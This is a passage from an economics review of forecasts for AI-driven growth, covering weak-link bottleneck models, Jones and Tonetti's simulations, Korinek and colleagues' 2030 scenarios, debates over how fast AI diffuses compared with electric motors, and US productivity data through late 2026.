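Suppose each unit of output takes 100 hours of work, and AI takes over tasks that account for 20 of those hours, at no cost. The other tasks still take 80 hours. If the displaced workers move to those tasks, the same 100 hours of work produce 1.25 units, or 25 percent more. A faster or smarter AI can't raise output further unless it takes over more of the tasks. If the displaced workers can't do any of the remaining work, output doesn't rise. Economists call tasks that limit output in this way bottlenecks or weak links.

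A gain of 25 percent over ten years would still add 2.3 percentage points a year to growth, enough to double the usual US rate. The gain rises steeply as fewer tasks remain for people to do, because all the workers can concentrate on them.

The 25 percent limit holds only if people keep buying everything in the same proportions. The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly they shift towards what AI makes cheap. If the elasticity is 0.3, a 10 percent fall in the relative price of something leads people to use about 3 percent more of it. The table shows how many times larger output becomes if AI does part of the work for free and every displaced worker moves to the remaining work. The table ignores limits from capital and land.

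| Share of work that AI takes over | Fixed proportions | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 75% | 4 | 7 | 16 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 |

Clancy and Besiroglu argue over numbers like these. Besiroglu claims that even if a quarter of all tasks could never be automated, automating the rest could still multiply output by 10 to 100. Gains that large are possible with an elasticity of 0.5 or more, but at 0.3 output rises only about sevenfold. He adds that high prices for the remaining human work would give companies a strong reason to automate it next.

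Clancy replies that companies have always had that reason, yet a century of automation did not speed up growth. He explains this with a model from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones. Suppose researchers must complete many tasks to keep technology advancing, and each task takes 1 percent more hours every year because the easy discoveries have already been made. If machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, the freed researchers make up for the growing difficulty, and progress stays steady. Progress speeds up only if automation goes much faster or covers every task. The model fits the twentieth century well, but we can't use it to predict how fast AI will automate work in the next decade.

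### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put both forces into one model and fit it to US data since 1950. In the model, each task goes to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Automation produces new ideas, which improve the machines and make further automation worthwhile. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, so the least productive tasks greatly limit total output.

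They begin with a simple calculation. Software is about 2 percent of the economy, and if AI made it unlimited and free, GDP would rise by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less at 0.3. They take cognitive work to be a third of GDP, and if AI did all of it with unlimited productivity, GDP would rise by only 18 percent. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the Journal of Economic Perspectives, cites a similar figure of 19 percent from Jones's article in that journal.

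The 18 percent figure describes the economy just after the shock, before anything else changes. The people who used to do the cognitive work have not found new work, so they produce nothing. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, doubling the labour there, the same formula would give a rise of about 48 percent, even with no new capital.

The full simulations let people and capital move. In the version that continues past patterns, machines improve at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improve 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and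 approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the slides for a talk in May, Jones (2026) raised the 2040 growth figure to 13 percent. The model is still preliminary.

The path of the next decade therefore depends on how fast machines improve across the economy, and hardly at all on whether AI ever takes over the last few tasks. In the slower version, the paths with and without complete automation look the same for 75 years.

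The versions differ so much because the feedback between output and research is stronger in some than in others. If output rises by 1 percent and part of the increase funds research, the resulting ideas eventually raise output again. In the slower version they raise it by another 0.95 percent, so each round is slightly smaller than the last. In the computer version they raise it by about 2 percent, so each round is larger and growth explodes. Even then, the explosion takes about 40 years because weak links in the economy hold growth back until then.

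Both versions have problems. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by having ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over, a method they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The computer version starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent a year, more than twice the latest US rate. Growth did not break with its trend that year, though the version may describe what would happen after such a break.

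Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises an earlier draft for containing little that is specific to AI. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves everything at once, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. It has no way for AI research to improve AI faster than other technologies, and its main values come from decades when AI hardly mattered. Coey suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment in AI, but concedes that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

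Clancy's reply to Besiroglu answers part of this, since the historical data already include companies' efforts to automate expensive work. It doesn't answer the point about AI improving itself, which has no close historical parallel. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post prompted by a talk by Jones, argues that the remaining disagreement is mostly about robots. Its author expects general-purpose robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, partly because AI can complete ever longer computer tasks. Progress on computer tasks is weak evidence that robots will be able to nurse patients or rewire a house, because they would also need suitable hardware and must not hurt anyone.

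### Three scenarios for 2030

Jones also worked with Korinek and colleagues on the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. Their model can produce growth of 15 percent within four years, mainly because its fastest scenario assumes that AI spreads much faster through office work. They do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

The inputs to the scenarios include how far AI spreads, how much it saves and what happens to workers. AI replaces the worker in 50 percent of its uses in the modest scenario, 75 percent in the substantial one and 90 percent in the extreme one. One new human task appears for every two that AI takes over in the modest scenario, and none appear in the extreme one. Displaced office workers find it harder to change occupation in the faster scenarios. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is set at 0.5. In the scenarios, AI affects only cognitive occupations such as management,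 sales and office work, which employ 62 percent of US workers.

| Start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

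Growth in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario is nearly 17 percent in ordinary percentages (they measure it in logarithms). Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than without AI, and wages in all other occupations are 34 percent higher, because workers such as electricians and carers have become scarce relative to everything else. Total labour income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, so nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

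In the extreme scenario, GDP rises more than twice as much as total factor productivity. Automated work needs computers and buildings, so the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that investors will supply capital more readily than past saving suggests, because companies can raise money worldwide for computing capacity and build it in a year or two. This assumption is reasonable for data centres, but much of the growth in the extreme scenario depends on it.

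How fast AI would have to spread is a better test of the scenarios. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of the economy's tasks and that people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of the total. By 2030 that 1.4 percent rises to 4 percent in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. The extreme scenario requires a roughly twentyfold increase in three and a half years, and even the substantial one requires an eightfold increase. New technologies have usually spread much more slowly.

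Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains were growing (Brown 2026, *How AI might reshape the economy*). But the scenarios differ little until after 2027, so GDP figures alone won't distinguish them for some time. The model omits recessions, financial crises and political opposition to data centres, which could slow growth, and advances in robotics, which could speed it up.

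### Does double-digit growth need all five assumptions?

Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep improving very quickly, but they doubt that double-digit growth is near. Moll has bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). He and Imas list five assumptions that they say must all hold for double-digit growth to happen. The list is useful, but the models suggest that some of the assumptions are stricter than they need to be.

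Very fast growth seems to require fast automation, but the automation need not reach the whole economy. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines have been taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and growth of 10 percent would require roughly 6.5 percent a year. In the extreme scenario, growth passes 15 percent with AI doing 30 percent of the work and none of the physical tasks. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports results from the group's own growth model, in which growth may exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. By the hours arithmetic, automating 30 percent of all work raises output by 43 percent in total, which is about two years of growth at 20 percent. Growth can therefore reach that rate well before full automation, but only while AI is taking over new tasks very quickly.

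Moll and Imas also assume that people keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. GDP growth is the average growth rate of all products, weighted by spending on each. An industry that has 20 percent of spending and grows by 50 percent a year adds 10 percentage points to GDP growth. If falling prices cut its share to 5 percent, the same growth adds only 2.5 points. This effect can be large, as in computing. Jones notes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet information technology accounts for only a few percent of the economy.

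This is a strong objection to the view that one booming industry will lift the whole economy, but it is weaker if AI keeps moving into new kinds of work, because each newly automated task starts with a large share of spending. The extreme scenario still produces double-digit growth, even though the share of spending on automated work can fall as that work gets cheaper. Growth without limit requires Moll and Imas's version, in which consumers want no goods that still need human labour or scarce materials, but a few years of very fast growth do not.

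Someone must also buy the output, and firms must invest to produce it. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, discusses the writer Martin Ford's argument that an automated economy will decline because workers are also its customers. But owners of capital can spend or invest their income, and governments can tax it and pay it out. In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn as much as they would have without AI, though many of them lose badly. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, argues that large-scale automation pushes up investment's share of output, and that the shrinking consumer market may leave too little profit to reward further AI innovation. So growth needs both buyers and investment, but weak investment is a greater danger than a lack of wages to spend. Korinek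 and colleagues can't test the danger of falling demand, because their model leaves out the effect of job losses on spending.

AI-driven cyberattacks could destroy some of the gains. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the harms forward, since an attacker needs to break only one link in a chain. A bad enough attack on the financial system could cause a recession in any scenario. But the economy can still grow despite such attacks. If they cost 3 percent of GDP every year, GDP would be lower but would grow at the same rate after the initial drop. To reduce growth from 12 percent to 9 percent year after year, the damage would have to keep increasing by about 3 percent of GDP annually.

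The last of the five assumptions is that AI automates research and so makes technology advance explosively. This contributes little to the 15 percent growth in the extreme scenario. Faster research raises the scenario's stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because new ideas take decades to have their full effect and research still depends on physical tasks such as experiments. Discoveries have also become harder to make. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites the finding that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. If AI doubled research effort once, that would therefore offset only 13 years of increasing difficulty.

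However, Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound. They also don't model AI speeding up its own development, and instead include the results of any such progress in their inputs. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes the extreme scenario as "likely driven by recursively self-improving AI systems". Double-digit growth by 2030 probably requires AI to speed up its own development, though it may not require AI to transform physics or medicine.

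The assumptions are also linked. AI that could take over half of office work in four years would probably be very good at AI research too, and the profits from it would attract investment. Multiplying separate probabilities for each assumption would therefore understate the chance of double-digit growth.

Moving people to new work may be a harder limit. Suppose the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, and AI has to raise that to 10 percent for a decade. By the hours arithmetic, AI would have to automate 53 percent of all work in that time, or 31 percent if the elasticity is 0.5, and the displaced workers would have to become productive elsewhere. By comparison, farming's share of US employment fell by about 13 percentage points over the three decades from 1940 to 1970.

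## How long new technology takes to spread

In their two faster scenarios, Korinek and colleagues assume that the use of AI at work will grow many times over by 2030. But electricity took decades to spread through firms, households and institutions, a process economists call diffusion.

### The argument of "AI as Normal Technology"

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread too. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, starts from the premise that a better AI model does not change the economy by itself. Someone has to build a useful product with the model, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change how they work. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference divide this process into four stages, each with its own limits on how fast it can happen.

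| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps | The gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
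| Adaptation | Software made to order for each user | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A model can do very well at the first stage without being much use at the second. AI systems can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't to answer exam questions. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a detailed commentary on the essay, makes the general point that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it tends to resemble professional work.

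Narayanan also thinks that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. If so, slow adoption would slow the technology itself, as it did with driverless cars. This part of the argument looks weaker than it did in 2025, because AI has since improved very quickly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and a model can practise without customers. The argument may still hold for work whose results are harder to check.

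Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes can do serious harm. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of the essay, the economist Batabyal notes that many systems in such fields still use decades-old statistical methods. In a September 2025 guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor report that the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. Those figures are old now, but doctors still face malpractice claims, and regulators still have to approve medical devices.

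Organisations and laws can take longer still. US air traffic control runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from failing to modernise it is obvious. In an interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan describes a future in which developers generate software on the spot for each team that needs it, instead of selling finished programs. He expects this change to take decades and thinks the pace of AI progress has little effect on how long it will take. His example is bold, because AI has advanced faster in programming than in almost any other field.

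Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will have large effects. They expect generative AI, which produces text, images and code, to play a part in most office work eventually, and more and more jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and supervising it. They also do not forecast that AI will stop improving. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025 and some of them turned to the essay, they replied that these readers had probably misunderstood it. They deny only that better AI will remove the obstacles at the later stages. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, reasonably objects that "normal" is the wrong word for such large changes.

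Their expectations for the mid-2030s are less clear. They describe their forecast as the median outcome and give no probabilities. They told the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI soon surpassing people at everything, that 2027 would be much like 2025, but they declined to describe 2035. Their view therefore supports a status quo forecast for the next few years, but the second half of the decade could still look quite different.

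### Factories and electric motors

The essay's main historical comparison is with factory electrification. Inventors had a working light bulb by 1879, and generating stations had opened in London and New York by 1881. Yet in 1900 there was little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network's account of a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David.

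The reason was how people built factories. One large steam engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners stacked the machines on several floors around it and ran all the belts at the same speed. Replacing the steam engine with one big electric motor saved some fuel and changed little else. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter buildings on one floor, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, places this change between 1880 and 1930 and considers the extra output from the same workers and capital more important than the energy saved.

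The shares below come from horsepower figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*.

| Year | Electric motors' share of US factory power | Part of this running on purchased electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 37% |
| 1904 | 12% | 28% |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% |
| 1914 | 39% | 44% |
| 1919 | 55% | 57% |
| 1929 | 82% | 64% |

Electric motors did not supply half of factory power until almost 40 years after the first power stations opened. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, show that productivity growth in manufacturing rose sharply after the First World War, and they credit the new kind of factory. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause. But this evidence is mostly about timing. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina, explains that electricity's effect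 on the factories that adopted it is hard to measure because the original census returns for individual factories no longer exist.

We can use the same figures to test forecasts about AI. Motors supplied about 0.25 percent of factory power in 1889 and, assuming a steady growth rate, reached 1.4 percent around 1895. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people used AI for the same share of the economy's work in mid-2026. Motors reached 4 percent three and a half years later, which matches the modest scenario almost exactly. From 1.4 percent, they took about nine years to reach 12 percent and sixteen to reach 30 percent. In the substantial and extreme scenarios, respectively, AI reaches those shares in three and a half years.

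If AI spread as fast as electric motors did, it would do about 13 percent of the economy's work by 2036. That is almost three times the 4.6 percent that Acemoglu assumes, though the comparison is rough because the figure for motors is a share of horsepower, not of work. With his saving of 14.4 percent per task, productivity would rise by about 2 percent over the decade. If AI removed 90 percent of the labour from those tasks, productivity would rise by about 6 percent. So even someone who thinks AI will spread no faster than electricity did should probably expect a larger productivity gain than Acemoglu does.

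Computers raised productivity sooner than electricity did. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's paper, counts from the memory chip and microprocessor of 1969 and 1970. The productivity boom came about 25 years later, compared with roughly 40 for electricity. If the delay shrank again in the same proportion, AI's boom would come about 16 years after its breakthrough. That would be 2033 counting from the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, or 2038 counting from ChatGPT. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, but they show how much a ten-year forecast can depend on the starting date.

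### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay may come from how statisticians measure productivity. Suppose a firm with 100 workers produces $10 million of goods a year. It takes five of them off production for a year to redesign its work around a new technology, and output falls to $9.5 million. Measured productivity falls by 5 percent, because the national accounts mostly leave out the firm's investment in a better way of working. If output then rises to $11 million with everyone back in production, measured productivity rises by 16 percent, although the true gain is 10 percent.

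The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it climbs. Weak figures in a technology's early years therefore don't prove that the technology is useless or that a boom is coming, since productivity dips when firms reorganise, whether or not they gain from it later.

The J-curve might explain a few years of disappointing productivity growth, but it could hardly conceal explosive growth over a whole decade. If American firms spent an extra 1 percent of all working time on reorganising around AI, measured productivity would be about 1 percent lower than otherwise, but this would reduce growth only once. Growth would be a full percentage point lower every year only if the share of working time spent on reorganisation kept rising by a point a year, which is implausible over a decade.

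### Adoption lags across countries

People who expect slow change often cite a much longer record. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Later work gives similar averages. Comin and Mestieri (2022), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, estimate 42 years for 25 technologies, and *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, estimates 41 years for 31.

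These averages are less informative about AI in the United States than they seem. An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, and the average includes many poor countries that waited a long time for railways and telephones. The lag doesn't measure how long firms in a rich country take to use a technology widely once it is available. By this definition, AI's lag is very short, since people in most of the world could use a chatbot soon after its release.

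The lags have also been getting shorter. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, reports that the gap between countries in their use of a technology typically closed by about 4 percent a year, which halves it in 17 years. The gap closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

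Even so, a technology can arrive quickly but be little used. The WIPO paper finds that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. Comin and colleagues found that when they measured how much people used a technology, its spread did not follow the usual S-shaped curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. Fitting such a curve to the number of AI users is therefore a weak basis for forecasting AI's economic effect.

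### How fast people have taken up generative AI

Generative AI has spread very quickly, measured by how many people have tried it. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares a representative survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 with early data on personal computers and the internet, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. Nearly 40 percent of adults had used generative AI within two years, whereas the Harvard Gazette (2024) reports 20 percent for the internet after two years and 20 percent for the PC after three. At work, generative AI had spread about as fast as the PC.

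The numbers shrink as the definition of use gets stricter.

| Measure, United States, second half of 2024 | Share |
|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | nearly 40% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 23% |
| Workers who used it every working day | 9% |
| Working hours in which people used it | 1–5% |
| Working hours saved, by workers' own estimates | 1.4% |

Saving 1.4 percent of working time frees about 34 minutes in a 40-hour week. If people's estimates are right, that is a lot for a two-year-old technology, but far too little to transform the economy. Both sides of the debate can accurately cite different rows of this survey to support their view.

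Use has grown gradually since then. According to Poleg, who tracks the survey's quarterly results, nearly four in ten employed adults used generative AI for work in the second quarter of 2026, up from about three in ten in late 2024. Poleg describes this as use in the past week, but Bick and colleagues use a looser definition, asking only whether people use it for their job. The share of work hours assisted by generative AI and the share saved by it are also rising slowly.

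In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call adoption "widespread but shallow". According to a St. Louis Fed summary, more than 80 percent of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40 percent have at least half. The drop is much steeper for single tasks. In more than 40 percent of tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do the task use AI for it, but at least half do in less than 3 percent.

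People who do very similar work often differ in whether they use AI. The same models are available to all of them, so limits on what AI can do are unlikely to explain most of the difference. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) also finds large differences in adoption between the United States and Europe and within Europe. Differences in the workforce and the mix of firms account for an important part of these gaps. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that diffusion has its own pace. Use could therefore grow a lot without further progress in AI, if workers who don't use it copied their colleagues who do.

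Firms report less AI use than workers do. In November 2025, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from Census Bureau data that 11 percent of Americans worked at firms that had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. That was one percentage point lower than shortly before. Firms are asked a narrower question than workers are, and managers may not know what their staff do with a chatbot.

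In a passage quoted in the critique *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and suggest that generative AI may be spreading more slowly than the PC did, if we account for how much people use each. This is plausible, because someone who paid thousands of dollars for a computer in 1984 probably used it often, while trying a chatbot costs nothing. But no comparable figures exist for hours of PC use in those years, so nobody can be sure.

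Their argument about ChatGPT's user numbers is weaker. They dismiss the statistic that it gained 100 million users in two months, arguing that early growth mostly reflects curiosity, and they point out in the guide that it had only about 200 million a year later. But growth then picked up again, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Curiosity alone can't explain that, although some weekly users may only ask it simple questions.

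Other observers agree that AI still plays a small part in ordinary life. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a roundtable of historians in November that people were adopting it "in the most normal way imaginable". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) is enthusiastic about the technology, but in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* he calls it "a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks the full change could take a century. So far he sees hardly any new goods from AI like the lamps and washing machines that electricity gave households.

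### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

The most obvious weakness in the comparison with electricity is that AI needs no new wiring. In 1909 factories still generated nearly two-thirds of the electricity for their own motors, and the rest came from utilities that had to build power stations and lines. AI reaches customers over internet connections they already have, so hundreds of millions of people can use a better model within hours of its release.

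Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but distinguish deployment, which makes a product available, from diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and for what. They think instant deployment has made diffusion only slightly faster. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day.

Later events weaken their example. GPT-5 chose the reasoning model automatically when a question called for it, and by their own account use of reasoning models rose dramatically. Because the product changed, users did not have to learn anything. No equivalent change was possible with electric motors, so some of the learning that slowed earlier technologies may take much less time with AI.

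Critics also expect AI to help companies adopt it. An agent can already write the code that connects it to a company's old software, and it could train the staff or document how they work. The blogger theahura, in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), sees no reason why AI could not eventually do anything a person can, including managing other AIs. If AI still lacks the experience to do a job, a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings. This is also a response to Narayanan's argument about learning by doing, though the recordings will not always include what makes someone good at the job.

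Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most obstacles lie outside the technology. A better model cannot change who is liable for a medical error or make a legislature act. They add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not holding it back, because earlier software had already made them quick. In law, faster drafting may just lead both sides to file more documents.

Their reply is convincing for hospitals, courts and air traffic control, where someone else has to permit changes, but much less so for marketing, software or back-office work, where a manager can reorganise a department without asking anyone. New firms also have no old routines to change, and if they can do the work far more cheaply, established firms will have to follow or lose customers. No one has good figures on how much of the economy needs outside permission to change. The pace of the next decade probably depends more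 on that share than on whether AI is a "normal" technology.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's impacts may arrive gradually, but argues that a slow start tells us little about what follows and that the impacts may still become unlike those of any earlier technology. Its author nevertheless thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. The paper and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay therefore disagree less about the next ten years than their titles suggest.

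### How the authors' view changed in 2026

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research to build better AI. They thought the field was nowhere close to it and that their framework would hold even if it happened, because the obstacles to using AI would remain. They conceded only in a footnote in the guide that they were more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it.

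By July 2026 the thesis included this concession. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement. He still does not think any laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work. He also compares AI's scale to that of the industrial revolution.

In November, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani founded a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, partly to measure AI's progress towards self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly but still think that people and organisations will set the pace of change. They now put more weight on removing obstacles. If clinical trials hold up new drugs, for instance, they want to know how to make trials faster. If they succeed, the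 effects that Kapoor and Narayanan expected in their essay to take decades would come sooner.

In their first tests, AI agents could not yet do open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve. Better results would not by themselves refute the claim about diffusion, and a reader of their newsletter has asked what would, if both fast and slow adoption can count as normal. One possible answer is a rapid rise in the share of work done with AI. If that share reached 12 percent by 2030, AI would have spread more than twice as fast as electric motors did from the same starting point, and the comparison with electricity would no longer be much use for forecasting.

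## What AI had changed by late 2026

US productivity improved in the years after ChatGPT's launch. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' December release, *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau's November estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 2.1 percent. In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020, but single quarters are erratic, and the first estimate for this one was 3.6 percent.

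Output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, which is about the post-war average, after poor growth in the 2010s. Economists disagree about whether AI contributed much to the improvement.

### Is AI behind the productivity upturn?

Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve judge AI's effect on productivity to be small so far, and think the productivity upturn mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. They expect large and lasting effects later. The economist Alex Imas at first agreed that the gains measured on single tasks were not visible in national statistics, but he changed his mind in March 2026. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review he keeps updating, he writes that newly revised data show signs of AI's effect. He notes that Jason Furman, a former White House economist who had been sceptical, had come to share this view.

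Furman's figures, which Imas quotes, provide a check on the timing. Productivity grew by 2.2 percent a year over the six years to the end of 2025 and by 2.5 percent a year over the last two, so growth over the first four must have averaged about 2.1 percent a year.

| Period | Output per hour, growth per year |
|---|---|
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to end of 2023 | about 2.1% |
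| End of 2023 to end of 2025 | 2.5% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

A little more than half of the improvement came before 2024, when few firms had done much with generative AI, so Carollo and colleagues are right about that part. AI could explain the later rise of a little under half a percentage point a year. If it explains all of that rise, AI is already adding about as much as the low end of the OECD's forecast for the United States, and several times as much as Acemoglu expects. But two years is a short time, and productivity growth has often moved by half a point for other reasons.

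Data revisions can also be as large as the effect being measured. In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that the AI take-off had become visible, partly because statisticians had lowered their count of new jobs by about 403,000 while GDP stayed strong. That revision equals roughly a quarter of one percent of US payroll jobs, so by itself it raises measured productivity by about the same percentage.

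Comparing industries is a better test. If AI were the cause, productivity should have sped up most in the industries most exposed to it, such as information, finance and professional services. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), finds that productivity does grow faster in these industries. But the trends in more and less exposed industries have been fairly consistent over time, so a recent technology can't explain most of the gap.

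Company executives are more positive, though mostly about the future. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at typical US firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that they perceive larger gains than their firms' accounts show. According to Imas's summary of the survey, AI raised revenue per worker in 2025 by about 0.8 percent in finance and high-skill services, and by about 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The gains came mainly from new products and from reaching more customers. Some of those customers presumably came from competitors, in which case the national gain would be smaller than the sum of what firms report.

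Imas also covers a larger survey, of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. It found that about 70 percent of firms used AI, and more than 80 percent saw no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected a total productivity gain of 1.4 percent over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year.

Firms also mention AI more than they used to when they explain their productivity to investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). The bank's researchers analysed nearly 490,000 earnings calls. They still found no measurable rise in national productivity, Lichtenberg's *Fed study* (2026) reports, though one of them suggested that AI may be producing real gains that the statistics can't capture. That is possible, but managers also have an obvious reason to mention AI to investors.

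### From faster work to finished products

Experiments have found large gains in programming, one of the main uses of AI at work. Imas describes three trials with nearly 5,000 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Those with an AI assistant completed 26 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). They also tested their code more often, but a smaller share of the tests succeeded.

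Programmers can misjudge how much AI helps them. The evaluation group METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They took 19 percent longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The sample was small and the tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current AI. But the developers' mistaken beliefs are still a problem for estimates of national productivity gains that rely on asking workers how much time they saved.

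Even if AI does speed up coding, it may not produce much more software that people want. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent and software releases by 30 percent, but that downloads did not rise to match.

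At the upper figure, programmers were doing more than twice as much coding for each release as before. Some of the extra code may have gone into better releases, or into internal tools that nobody downloads. Reviewing, testing and deciding what to build also take time, and are the kind of bottleneck that limits growth in Jones and Tonetti's model. Downloads are also limited because people have only so much use for new apps.

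The figures for coding and releases suggest that only a sixth of the gain from faster work reaches the market. If so, forecasts based on task speed are much too high, and the estimates of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year from records of Claude use would shrink to between 0.1 and 0.3 points. But software is just one industry, and the fraction will probably rise as companies reorganise.

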